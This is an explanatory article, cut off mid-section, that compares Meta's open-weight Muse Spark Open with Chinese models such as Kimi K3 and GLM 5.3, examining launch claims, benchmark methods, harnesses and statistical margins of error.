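# Muse Spark Open against Chinese open-weight models: what the benchmarks show

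## The release and what Meta claimed

Muse Spark Open is a large AI model made by Meta. On 15 October 2026 Meta published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware could download and run it. Meta's main claim is in the title of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Chinese companies have dominated open-weight models for the past couple of years, so many readers wanted to know how Muse Spark Open compares with the best models from China. The news agency AFP reported that Meta claimed to rival the Chinese models and sometimes outperform them. Other outlets, working from the same launch material, reported that Chinese models were ahead on coding. These reports are hard to reconcile, partly because the coverage conflated three separate statements, which take some vocabulary to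 distinguish.

### Open weights, parameters and scores

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The makers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and train it further, subject to the developer's licence.

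"Open-weight" is a weaker description than "open source" because the licence can substantially restrict how people use the weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. Lambert (2026) describes the conditions in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, an analysis for the newsletter Interconnects. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy it. Users must also accept a list of permitted and forbidden uses. All of these terms also apply to the model's outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

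Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that much of the network consists of parallel blocks ("experts"), only a few of which are used for each token (a word or piece of a word). NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that the model uses 8 of its 256 experts per token. It has 816 billion parameters, the numbers a model stores, of which 42 billion, or about 5%, are active, meaning they are used for any given token. That share is larger than 8/256 because some parts of the network run on every token. The total determines how much memory a machine needs to hold the model, while the active count roughly determines how much computing each token takes, so the model needs much less computing than its total size suggests.

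Meta built the model mainly for agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or other software. NVIDIA contrasts these with single-shot coding, where the model writes one function or unit test. An agentic coding task might involve changing code across dozens of files, running the tests, reading the failures and trying again.

Scores on such tasks depend on the harness and the reasoning effort as well as the model, so two equally good models can score differently on the same benchmark. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, prompts, time limits and retries during a test. A model that is allowed to retry a failed step, or that has two hours instead of one, will usually finish more tasks. Reasoning effort is a setting, with levels such as high, xhigh and max, that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Higher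 levels tend to raise both the score and the cost.

It also matters whether a score comes from the model's developer or from an outside organisation. In April, Fortune (2026) recalled that Meta had boosted the published results for Llama 4, an earlier model, by using specialised, unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks, and had later admitted it. The general version that users received did not perform as well. This is a good reason to want outside scores for the October release, though it is not evidence that Meta's own scores are wrong. Open weights make checking easier, since a tester can download and run exactly the model that Meta released.

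### Where the model came from

Muse Spark Open has a context window of 1 million tokens, which is the amount of material it can take in at once. NVIDIA says this is enough for an entire software project with thousands of files. The model accepts text, images, video and audio. Meta worked with Apple so that it can run on two high-end desktop computers.

The model Meta released as Muse Spark Open in October already existed. Meta had made its name in open weights with the Llama family, launched in February 2023, but by this summer that commitment had "blurred", according to an August article in Fortune (2026). The first Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. On 10 August Meta changed direction again, releasing a small open model called Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, and promising the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's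 *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). By early September Meta also had Muse Spark 1.3. It had not decided whether to open that version but still planned to open 1.2, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta released Muse Spark Open about nine weeks after its August promise.

The text of the launch post gives no version number, but the Meta engineers behind PyTorch, a programming framework the company created, announced the same release under the title *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). They describe it as building on the August release, with additional safety post-training, which is training done after the main training run to add skills or safety behaviour. The developer of a closed model can run filters on its own servers, but a downloaded copy has none of these, so Meta trained more resistance to misuse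 into the weights themselves. The model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, still recommends that anyone deploying the model add their own guardrails.

The PyTorch post says the open model "shares the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3", which could cause confusion. According to Lambert, many observers suspected that Meta had taken a newer model and broken it during safety training. Lambert thinks the open model is much more likely to be a safety-tuned version 1.2. If so, the extra training lowered its score by only one point on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The title of the PyTorch post supports Lambert's view. The sentence about the base model is also consistent with it if versions 1.2 and 1.3 came from the same main training run and differ in the training that followed. Scores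 that Meta published for Muse Spark 1.2 or 1.3 belong to slightly different models and may not apply to the open model.

Muse Wonder ranks above all of these models. Meta unveiled it on 12 October, three days before the open release, and keeps it closed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a much larger and more advanced class of models" than Muse Spark, in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). So on the day of its release, Muse Spark Open was behind at least two other Meta models: a newer version of itself and the larger Muse Wonder.

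### The Chinese models

Four Chinese open-weight models matter most for the comparison. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI and GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Lambert dates their releases to 16 July and 18 August, thirteen and eight weeks before Muse Spark Open. Qwen3.8 comes from Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is somewhat weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Lambert places Muse Spark Open near it, behind those two models and above Z.ai's earlier GLM 5.2.

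*Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China* (Mousicos, 2026) calls the Z.ai model that ranks ahead of Meta's "GLM 5.5". Other accounts of the same ranking list GLM 5.3, so "GLM 5.5" is almost certainly an error and not a fifth rival.

Meta compared its October release with rival models from the summer, which slightly weakens its case. Lambert remarks that the industry was already wondering what Moonshot and Z.ai had been doing since then. But the weights Meta released were a version of an August model, so the models are closer in age than in release date.

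### Three statements, three speakers

In its launch post, Meta calls Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date". The PyTorch team repeats the phrase with "open-weights" for "open-weight", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in a post on X. Meta also promises "leading agentic capabilities" in the launch post and writes that the model "excels at long-horizon tasks, complex software engineering, and multi-step reasoning", without naming a competitor. The text of the post does not mention China, a Chinese company or a Chinese model, but the benchmark results that Meta published with the release compare Muse Spark Open with Chinese models.

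The stronger claim appears in an AFP report, published by The Straits Times as *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). AFP opens by saying Meta claims the model "rivals, and in some cases outperforms, similar products from leading Chinese developers". It later adds that Meta claims to compete "on a similar level" with Qwen, Kimi K3 and GLM. Neither sentence is a quotation from Meta. The report's direct quotations from the launch post, Wang and Zuckerberg do not compare the model with a Chinese one. The launch post also does not contain the phrase "match or beat" or anything close to it.

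AFP probably took the claim from Meta's table of results, though a spokesperson may have said something similar to reporters. 凤凰网's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, says that in this table Muse Spark Open leads the listed competitors on two tests, JobBench and MCP-Atlas, but trails Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 on terminal coding, long software-engineering tasks and a test of professional work. AFP's phrase "in some cases outperforms" fairly summarizes the leads but leaves out the tests where the model trails. AFP's sentence would also lead readers to think Meta had stated the comparison in words.

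The wording shifts slightly again in The Straits Times, which put an AI-generated summary above the AFP text. The summary repeats the comparison with China, then says Meta described Muse Spark Open as "its most capable US open-weight model". Changing "the" to "its" turns a claim about every American developer's models into one about Meta's own, which is much easier to meet.

Wang made the third statement, about Meta's own product line, in an interview with Reuters. According to 凤凰网, he said that Meta does not usually open its strongest models, for reasons of safety and capability, but considers it important to keep releasing good open ones and intends to do so. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, gives the two reasons as security and performance. Meta also said outright that Muse Spark Open performs below Muse Wonder, according to IT之家's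 *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), which relays a report by The Next Web. The same article notes the awkward contrast with Zuckerberg's remark on a podcast five weeks earlier that it was extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models and not release them.

Wang's remark is consistent with the written claim, which covers only open-weight models. Muse Wonder is American and more capable, but it is not open-weight. The remark is also irrelevant to how Muse Spark Open compares with Kimi K3. However, it means that a Chinese model could outperform Muse Spark Open without outperforming Meta's Muse Wonder.

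### What the word "US" does

Meta's written claim compares Muse Spark Open only with other open-weight models from the United States, so results that put Chinese models ahead do not refute it. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that the model scored 39 on the Intelligence Index at launch, behind two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44.

It also seems to be correct. Lambert, who criticises Meta's licence, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American-made open model "by quite some margin". But the competition was weak. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Reflection had announced Beam's scores that week but had not yet released the weights.

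Meta's lead would have been much narrower if it had written "Western" instead of "US" in its claim. The French company Mistral had just announced Mistral Large 4, which scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, one point below Meta's model. Neither model's weights were available yet, so the wider claim would also have depended on when Mistral released its weights.

The restriction avoids an unfavourable comparison, but there are also political and commercial reasons for it. Wang told Reuters that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these ought to come from the United States. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones are usually released first. For a company that prefers an American model, or whose customers do, the best US model is the relevant one even if it ranks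 below several Chinese models.

"Most capable" is the less precise part of the claim, since Meta's launch post doesn't define it or tie it to a particular test. It could reasonably be read as referring to a weighted average like the Intelligence Index. Someone who needs a model for terminal work or office tasks would want the scores on those tasks instead, and the models rank differently from one of those tests to the next.

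## Meta's scores on tool use and office work

In Meta's launch table, Muse Spark Open leads on two benchmarks, both outside coding. MCP-Atlas tests how well a model uses software tools, and JobBench is a set of agentic work tasks. One of its losses is also outside coding, on GDPval-AA, which covers professional work such as writing reports and building spreadsheets.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Muse Spark Open | Chinese models |
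| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas | Answer requests by calling software tools | 89.2 | Qwen3.8: 84.5 |
| JobBench | Carry out agentic work tasks | 61.8 | GLM 5.3: 61.4 |
| GDPval-AA | Produce professional documents, which a judge compares with other models' work | Behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 ahead |

Meta itself reported the MCP-Atlas and JobBench scores, including those for the Chinese models, which Aleinikov says Meta ran in its own harness. The GDPval-AA ranking comes from 凤凰网, whose summary of the table gives the order but not the scores.

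### Tool calls on MCP-Atlas

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting AI models to other software. An MCP server is a program that follows the standard and offers a model tools for tasks such as searching a database, reading a file or finding a place on a map. The data company Scale AI built MCP-Atlas to test whether models can combine such tools. Its 1,000 tasks draw on 36 real servers, which offer 220 tools in total.

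Each task is a request in ordinary language that doesn't name the tools. For example, someone might ask for a shop's total sales in euros when the sales are in a database and the exchange rate is on a website. The model has to find the right tools, call them with the right inputs and combine the results. A typical task takes three to six calls.

Scale grades only the final answer to each task. It lists the facts that a correct answer should contain, and another AI model checks how many of them are there. In Scale's first published version, an answer passes if it contains at least 75% of the facts, and the headline score is the percentage of tasks passed. Under that rule, 89.2 means that Muse Spark Open gave a mostly correct answer to about nine requests in ten, though some of those answers could still have a fact missing or wrong.

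Muse Spark Open leads Qwen3.8 by 4.7 points. It failed 10.8% of the tasks and Qwen3.8 failed 15.5%, so it had about 30% fewer failures. The lead is probably not luck, because it is larger than the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such scores. That margin is about 3 points with 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks, and about 4.2 points with only the 500 tasks that Scale has made public. Meta's figures may come from the smaller set, because NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a technical page on Meta's small open model, labels the equivalent row "MCP Atlas (Public)".

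However, the margin of error covers only random variation. Meta's harness may have suited its own model better than the others, and public test tasks can end up in any developer's training data.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta owns 49% of Scale, the company that built MCP-Atlas. It paid $14.3 billion for the stake in June 2025, before Scale published the benchmark. Meta also hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, who now leads its AI work.

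Meta might have seen the half of the tasks that Scale keeps private, but its stake in Scale alone is not evidence that it did. If Meta used only the public half for its launch table, which any developer can download, access to the private tasks would have helped much less.

A subtler effect seems more likely to me to matter in general, though it would be just as hard to detect from outside.

Scale mainly prepares training data for AI developers. If Meta trains on data from Scale, and the people preparing it share the benchmark designers' ideas about good tool use, Meta's models could do especially well on MCP-Atlas without anyone leaking a task. The models' skill would be real, but the score would overstate how well they handle other tools and requests.

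Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported MCP-Atlas scores for their own models, so Meta's competitors evidently consider the test fair enough to use. The stake gives little reason to assume that Meta's lead is false, but it does make an outside score worth having, and one is fairly easy to get because the weights are open and the tasks are public.

### A tie on JobBench

Muse Spark Open leads GLM 5.3 by 0.4 points on JobBench. That gap is too small to show which model is better unless JobBench is far more precise than agentic benchmarks usually are.

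If JobBench had 500 tasks and marked each one as passed or failed, a lead of 0.4 points would amount to two tasks. If the two models' results were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. Some of the luck cancels out because both models attempt the same tasks, but even if their results differed on only 10% of the tasks, the margin would be about 2.8 points. It would then take about 24,000 tasks to bring the margin down to 0.4, and benchmarks rarely have that many because agentic tasks are expensive to write and run. Partial credit and repeated runs can reduce the error further, though probably not to 0.4 points.

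Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers an earlier closed model, has an appendix of sample sizes and confidence intervals. A lead this small can't be counted as a win without a confidence interval.

It's also unclear how much JobBench adds to MCP-Atlas. Aleinikov describes JobBench as a test of "agentic work tasks", while *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, groups both benchmarks as tool-use leaderboards. If they largely measure the same skill, strong results on both are less impressive than they would be on two unrelated tests.

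The same article reports that Muse Spark 1.1 topped both leaderboards, even though it only tied with Z.ai's older GLM 5.2 on the Intelligence Index. So Meta's models were already unusually good at these two tests before the open release. That makes a fluke less likely, but it also suggests that Meta's models look better on these two tests than they would on a broader set.

### Professional work on GDPval-AA

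GDPval-AA builds on GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote GDPval's tasks based on their own work and included any files a worker would need. The tasks call for work such as a legal memo, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. OpenAI made 220 of them public, and Artificial Analysis (the "AA" in the name) used these to build its own test. Each model gets a computer environment and web access, and another AI model compares the finished work of two models at a time.

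These comparisons produce Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. On the usual scale, the judge prefers the higher-rated model's work about 64% of the time when the gap is 100 points, and about 76% of the time when it is 200. A high rating therefore shows that a model's work compares well with that of other models, but doesn't establish that an employer could use it. An AI judge may also favour neat formatting or length over accuracy.

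凤凰网 reports only the ranking, so Muse Spark Open could trail Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 by a little or a lot. With a 20-point gap, it would lose about 53% of comparisons, which few users would notice, while a 200-point gap would be obvious.

Results for Muse Glimmer, Meta's 30-billion-parameter open model, hint that the weakness is real. In the table on NVIDIA's page, Glimmer beats Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6-27B by 75.5 to 62.5 on MCP-Atlas, and leads on tests of web research, banking tasks and general agentic work. But on version 2 of GDPval-AA, it scores 953 to Qwen's 1141. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judge would prefer Qwen's work in about three of four comparisons.

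Two Meta models of very different sizes compare better with their Chinese rivals on tool calls than on professional documents. Meta's training may have improved tool use more than the quality of finished work. The difference may also come from who runs the tests. Developers can run MCP-Atlas themselves, with a harness of their choice, whereas Artificial Analysis normally produces the GDPval-AA ratings. If Meta took its launch figures from there, GDPval-AA, where its model loses, is also the closest to an independent score. Results for two models aren't enough to separate these explanations.

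### Video, audio and images

凤凰网's summary of the launch table mentions no test of images, audio, video or long documents. However, Aleinikov lists reading audio and video among Muse Spark Open's strengths compared with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. This could matter more than a few points on a text benchmark to someone who needs to process recordings.

Meta's launch post describes two demonstrations of the model working on desktop computers. In one, it used the video-editing program DaVinci Resolve to review footage frame by frame, find the strongest moments and crop them to a vertical format. In the other, it fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an app for the social network Mastodon. These examples are useful, but Meta chose them, and the post doesn't give a success rate or show a rival model attempting the same tasks.

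### How far these results support the AFP wording

AFP's phrase in The Straits Times was "rivals, and in some cases outperforms". The JobBench tie supports "rivals", at least for GLM 5.3 and this kind of work. MCP-Atlas is the only one of these tests with a lead clearly larger than chance would explain, so "in some cases" is generous for these results.

Muse Spark Open's lead on MCP-Atlas is a reasonable argument for trying it first when building a system that calls many software tools. It is a much weaker argument for someone who wants finished reports and spreadsheets, because Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 score higher on GDPval-AA, which tests that work more directly.

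## Meta's scores on coding

Muse Spark Open scored below the best Chinese models on coding in Meta's launch table. It got 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 60 on DeepSWE, which tests long software-engineering tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 scored higher on both.

### How Terminal-Bench works

A command line is a text window for controlling a computer by typing commands. Programmers use it to install software, search files, run programs and manage servers. It suits language models because the commands and the computer's replies are all text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed Terminal-Bench to test models on this kind of work, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of the previous version.

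Each task comes with a written instruction and a container, which is an isolated computer environment holding the files and software the model needs. The model runs commands until it ends its attempt or time runs out. Automated tests hidden from the model then check the final state of the container, but not the commands used to reach it. The model must pass every test to pass the task.

In one task in version 2.0, the model has to set up a server for a small website. The user wants to copy a repository (a folder whose changes the program Git records) from the server, add a page that says "hello world" and send the change back. The new page should then appear on the web server at port 8080.

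A sensible first step is to check which programs the container already has, then install Git and a web server if they are missing. The model also has to create the repository and set which folder the web server publishes. Git and the web server then both work, but they aren't connected, so a page sent to the repository doesn't reach the website. The usual solution is a hook, a short script that Git runs whenever someone sends a change, which in this case copies the new files into the published folder.

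A script grades the task by sending a change and requesting the page. If the model left out the hook or set the wrong file permissions, the page doesn't appear and the model gets no credit, even though most of its work was correct. A model that went through the user's steps before finishing would probably catch either mistake.

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 both have 89 tasks. The count for 2.1 comes from Meta's evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1, as quoted by Hacker News commenter GodelNumbering.

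### Long tasks on DeepSWE

DeepSWE is closer to a programmer's daily work on a large project. Most software-engineering benchmarks follow the pattern of SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere published in 2023. The model receives an existing project and a request, such as fixing a bug a user reported. It must find the relevant files and change them without breaking anything else. Automated tests check that the bug is gone and that older features still work.

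Long tasks are harder partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 97.5% of the time would finish about 60% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98.5% of the time would finish about 74%. Real models can notice and fix their mistakes, so this is only a rough picture, but it explains how models that seem similar on short requests can score quite differently on long ones.

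### The scores

These are the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores in Meta's table. The last column converts each lead into tasks, out of 89.

| Model | Score | Lead over Muse Spark Open, in points | Lead in tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 85.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 83.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 82.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 76.4 | – | – |

Muse Spark Open failed about 21 of the 89 tasks, and Kimi K3 failed about 13. Someone who has to fix the model's mistakes would have more than a third fewer to fix with Kimi K3.

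Aleinikov reports that Muse Spark Open scored 60 on DeepSWE. 凤凰网, relaying Reuters, says Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 were ahead on long software-engineering tasks but does not say by how much.

### Could the gap be luck?

If someone wrote another 89 terminal tasks of the same kind and difficulty, Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't score exactly 76.4 again. The new tasks would happen to suit it slightly better or worse. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a test that marks each task as passed or failed, it is

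√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. For Muse Spark Open, that gives √(0.764 × 0.236/89), or about 4.5 points. For Kimi K3, it is about 3.8 points.

If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(4.5² + 3.8²), or about 5.9 points. The 95% margin of error would be about 11.5 points, which is larger than the 8.6-point gap. By this calculation, Terminal-Bench would need about 160 tasks for an 8.6-point gap to exceed the margin. MCP-Atlas can detect smaller gaps between models because it has many more tasks.

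But this margin is probably too wide because, as on JobBench, the models attempted the same tasks. Only the tasks on which they disagree help to show which is better. Kimi K3's lead is about eight tasks, which could come from many different patterns of disagreement:

| Tasks only Kimi K3 solves | Tasks only Muse Spark Open solves | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models |
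| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 3.0 points | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.8 points | 4% |
| 14 | 6 | 4.9 points | 12% |
| 18 | 10 | 5.9 points | 18% |

The last row is roughly what would happen if the two models' failures were unrelated, and its standard error matches the one for separate sets of tasks. Models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so the correct row is probably higher in the table. The totals aren't enough to identify it, but anyone with the results for each task could do so in a few minutes.

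Repeated attempts also matter, because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted every task in version 2.0 five times, for 445 attempts in all. Its score of 82% was the average over those attempts.

Meta's figures seem to be averages too. A single pass through 89 tasks can't produce Kimi K3's 85.0, because the nearest possible scores are 84.3 and 85.4. Three attempts per task, 267 in all, can produce all four scores in the table, while one, two, four or five attempts can't. If Meta used all 89 tasks, three attempts per task is the simplest explanation, and would make Kimi K3's lead 23 successful attempts out of 267. Averaging reduces the variation between runs, so 4.5 points slightly overestimates the standard error, but the scores still depend on which 89 tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

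### Three rivals and a second test

The three rivals' leads on Terminal-Bench are all measured from the same Muse Spark Open score, so they are not independent results. If the benchmark's 89 tasks happened to suit Muse Spark Open badly, it would look too weak against Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 at once.

Still, coming behind three rivals is better evidence than coming behind one. Muse Spark Open's position could easily be luck, because each of four equally good models would have a one-in-four chance of coming last. On DeepSWE, which uses different tasks, it came behind both Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. The chance of coming last among three equally good models is one in three, so the chance of both results together is about one in twelve, or 8%.

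That figure doesn't account for the size of the gaps, and gaps as large as those on Terminal-Bench would make luck even less likely. But it holds only if nothing except skill and luck affects the scores, and a harness that suited Muse Spark Open badly could lower its score on both tests. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the harness was Meta's own and Meta had much more reason and opportunity to adapt it to its own model than to anyone else's. Moonshot also reports a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 88.3 for Kimi K3, higher than the score Meta reports for it, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3实测* (2026).

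So it is fairly safe to conclude that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 are better than Muse Spark Open at this kind of coding. The evidence for Qwen3.8 is weaker, because it leads by only about five tasks on one test and 凤凰网's summary doesn't include it among the models ahead on DeepSWE.

### A shortfall in Meta's own table

Meta's own scores are the basis for the headline of 凤凰网's launch report, which says that Meta's model trails Chinese models on some benchmarks.

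Developers have an interest in choosing tests and settings that favor their own models. A loss in Meta's table is more credible than a win because Meta could have left the row out. It is also stronger evidence than the same loss would be in a table from Moonshot or Z.ai. But it is better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is, because Meta's harness may have lowered the Chinese models' scores.

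Meta's launch post says Muse Spark Open was "built for coding and agentic work", and PyTorch calls it "a coding-optimized open-weight model". The results are weaker than these descriptions might suggest, though neither claims that the model is the best at coding. A model trained mainly for coding can still be worse at it than a competitor, especially a much larger one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open.

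In its post, PyTorch promises "higher first-attempt accuracy" without saying what it is higher than. This promise is easier to test, because a Terminal-Bench score averaged over separate attempts estimates how often a model succeeds on a given try. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, lower than all three Chinese models, so on this test the promise could hold only against other models, such as Meta's earlier ones.

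### How Meta's coding scores changed

The Muse models were weak at coding from the beginning. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the first Muse Spark, says the model led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and agentic work. Meta admitted "performance gaps" in both areas when it launched the model in April 2026, according to *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, AIMaster.ink's automated summary of an Ars Technica story.

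Meta's published scores then rose quickly. The figures for Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 come from DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, and those for 1.3 come from the developer site Tenten. The DeepSWE scores for all three use version 1.1 of the benchmark.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.2 | 53.0 | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9 | 59.3 | Muse Code |
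| Muse Spark 1.3 | 88.8 | 75.4 | Meta's internal framework for Terminal-Bench, mini-swe-agent for DeepSWE |
| Muse Spark Open | 76.4 | 60 | Unclear |

The last column makes it risky to compare scores down the other columns. Muse Code is Meta's coding agent, released with version 1.2. Agentpedia notes that nearly every bar in Meta's August charts pairs a different model with a different harness. In those charts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, beat Muse Spark 1.2 by 86.7 to 82.9 on Terminal-Bench and by 65.0 to 59.3 on DeepSWE. Some of that difference could come from Claude Code rather than the model.

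The same problem affects comparisons between Meta's own models. Meta's evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 used a harness that offered only bash, the standard Linux command-line program. If the 76.2 in the August chart came from that run, part of the 6.7-point gain in version 1.2 may be due to Muse Code. GodelNumbering also objects that the earlier run allowed up to 6 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, when none of the 89 tasks permits that many cores and only eight permit that much memory. Extra computing power could help a model finish slow jobs before the time limit.

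Version 1.3's 16-point gain on DeepSWE is harder to interpret because the harness changed along with the model, and the reasoning effort may have changed too. Meta ran version 1.3 with mini-swe-agent, a small public harness, at max reasoning effort. Users could not immediately use that setting because, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the company wanted to finish more safety testing before releasing it. Tenten notes that Meta's result was not an independent entry on DeepSWE's public leaderboard.

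Meta made progress on coding between April and September, since harness changes are unlikely to explain all of these gains. How much each version improved is much less certain.

### Did safety training lower the coding score?

Muse Spark Open is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. It scored 6.5 points below version 1.2 on Terminal-Bench, which would put it level with version 1.1. This could suggest that the safety training undid the progress made between the two versions.

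On DeepSWE, the open model scored 60 and version 1.2 scored 59.3, which is practically the same. If the open model had lost coding ability in general, its DeepSWE score should have dropped too, because small losses of reliability accumulate over long software-engineering tasks. Something more specific to Terminal-Bench therefore lowered its score there, unless the settings differed in a way that hid a loss on DeepSWE.

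The harness is the most likely cause. Version 1.2 was tested in Muse Code, which Meta designed for its own models. If Meta ran all the models in its October table in one plainer harness, that would explain why Muse Spark Open scored lower than version 1.2 and why Kimi K3 scored 3.3 points lower than Moonshot reported. Chance could also account for some of the difference, since 6.5 points is only about six tasks.

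Safety training could also have lowered the score through refusals. Terminal-Bench 2.0 includes some security tasks, such as cracking the password on an archive file, and a model trained to resist misuse may decline them. Six such refusals would explain the whole drop. Safety training would have little effect on the DeepSWE score if that benchmark's tasks are ordinary software work. Aleinikov's heading for the three models' safety results is "Fewer Jailbreaks, More Refusals", which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show that the models refused tasks on Terminal-Bench.

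Refused tasks would still count as failures, but part of Muse Spark Open's deficit against the Chinese models would then come from refusals rather than weaker coding. The gap would be smaller than 8.6 points for someone doing ordinary programming, and might be larger for a security researcher.

The logs of the failed tasks would show whether the model refused them or tried and failed. The two models could also be compared directly, because DataNorth lists Muse Spark 1.2 among the models Meta offered through its API, and anyone with enough hardware can run the open version. Running both on the same 89 tasks, in the same harness and at the same reasoning effort, would remove most of the uncertainty.

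## How Meta chose and ran its tests

Meta's launch post links to an evaluation methodology report, which covers the benchmark table, and to a model card with the safety results. Meta's decision about how to obtain scores for the Chinese models shaped the table more than any other choice. Aleinikov reports that Meta ran the models itself, in its own harness, and got lower Terminal-Bench scores for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 than Moonshot and Z.ai publish.

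### Where the rivals' scores came from

This year Meta has obtained rival models' scores in three ways. It has copied figures their makers published, run the models in their makers' own agent products, and run every model in one common harness.

| Meta release | How Meta obtained rivals' coding scores |
| --- | --- |
| Muse Spark (April) | Copied from the makers where available, otherwise run by Meta |
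| Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | Each rival in its maker's agent product, such as Claude Code or Kimi Code |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | A mix of Meta's runs, official leaderboards and makers' figures |
| Muse Spark Open (October) | Run by Meta in its own harness |

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes the April rule, which was fairly generous to competitors. On most tests, Meta reported the higher of the developer's figure and its own result. On coding and agentic tests, it used the developer's figure and ran the test itself only if there wasn't one. Meta also set every model to its highest reasoning effort.

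Makers' figures show each model at its best but come from different setups. Running each model in its own product is closer to what customers get, but mixes the model's quality with the product's. A common harness isolates the model better, as long as it suits all the models about equally well. According to DataNorth, Meta warned in its August methodology for version 1.2 that its tools and prompts might not be tuned to other companies' models.

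Under the April rule, the October table would have shown Moonshot's figure of 88.3 for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 instead of 85.0, so the change of method made Meta's deficit look smaller. It probably also lowered Meta's own score, since Muse Spark 1.2 had reached 82.9 in Muse Code and the open model got 76.4.

### Reasoning effort and number of attempts

Meta most likely ran Muse Spark Open at xhigh reasoning effort. Meta's model page lists that setting for version 1.2, and Artificial Analysis used it for the open model too, according to 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026).

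Meta seems to have changed the number of attempts per task between August and October. According to gmagazine, Meta's August methodology averaged five attempts at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the August scores fit that. Muse Spark 1.2's score of 82.9% matches 369 successes in 445 attempts, while three attempts per task (267 in total) could not produce a score that rounds to 82.9%. The October scores, as noted earlier, fit three attempts per task but not five.

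Three attempts is normal. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives three as the standard number and five for leaderboard entries. Using three instead of five makes the scores a little noisier but wouldn't favour any one model.

Muse Spark Open's score of 76.4 is, on its own, consistent with either three or five attempts, so Meta could instead have run its own model five times and taken the Chinese models' scores from an outside tester that makes three attempts. That would contradict Aleinikov's account, but the arithmetic alone can't rule it out.

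### How a harness changes a score

In the Terminal-Bench task described earlier, the model has to set up a website that updates whenever someone sends a change through Git. The harness affects the attempt at every stage:

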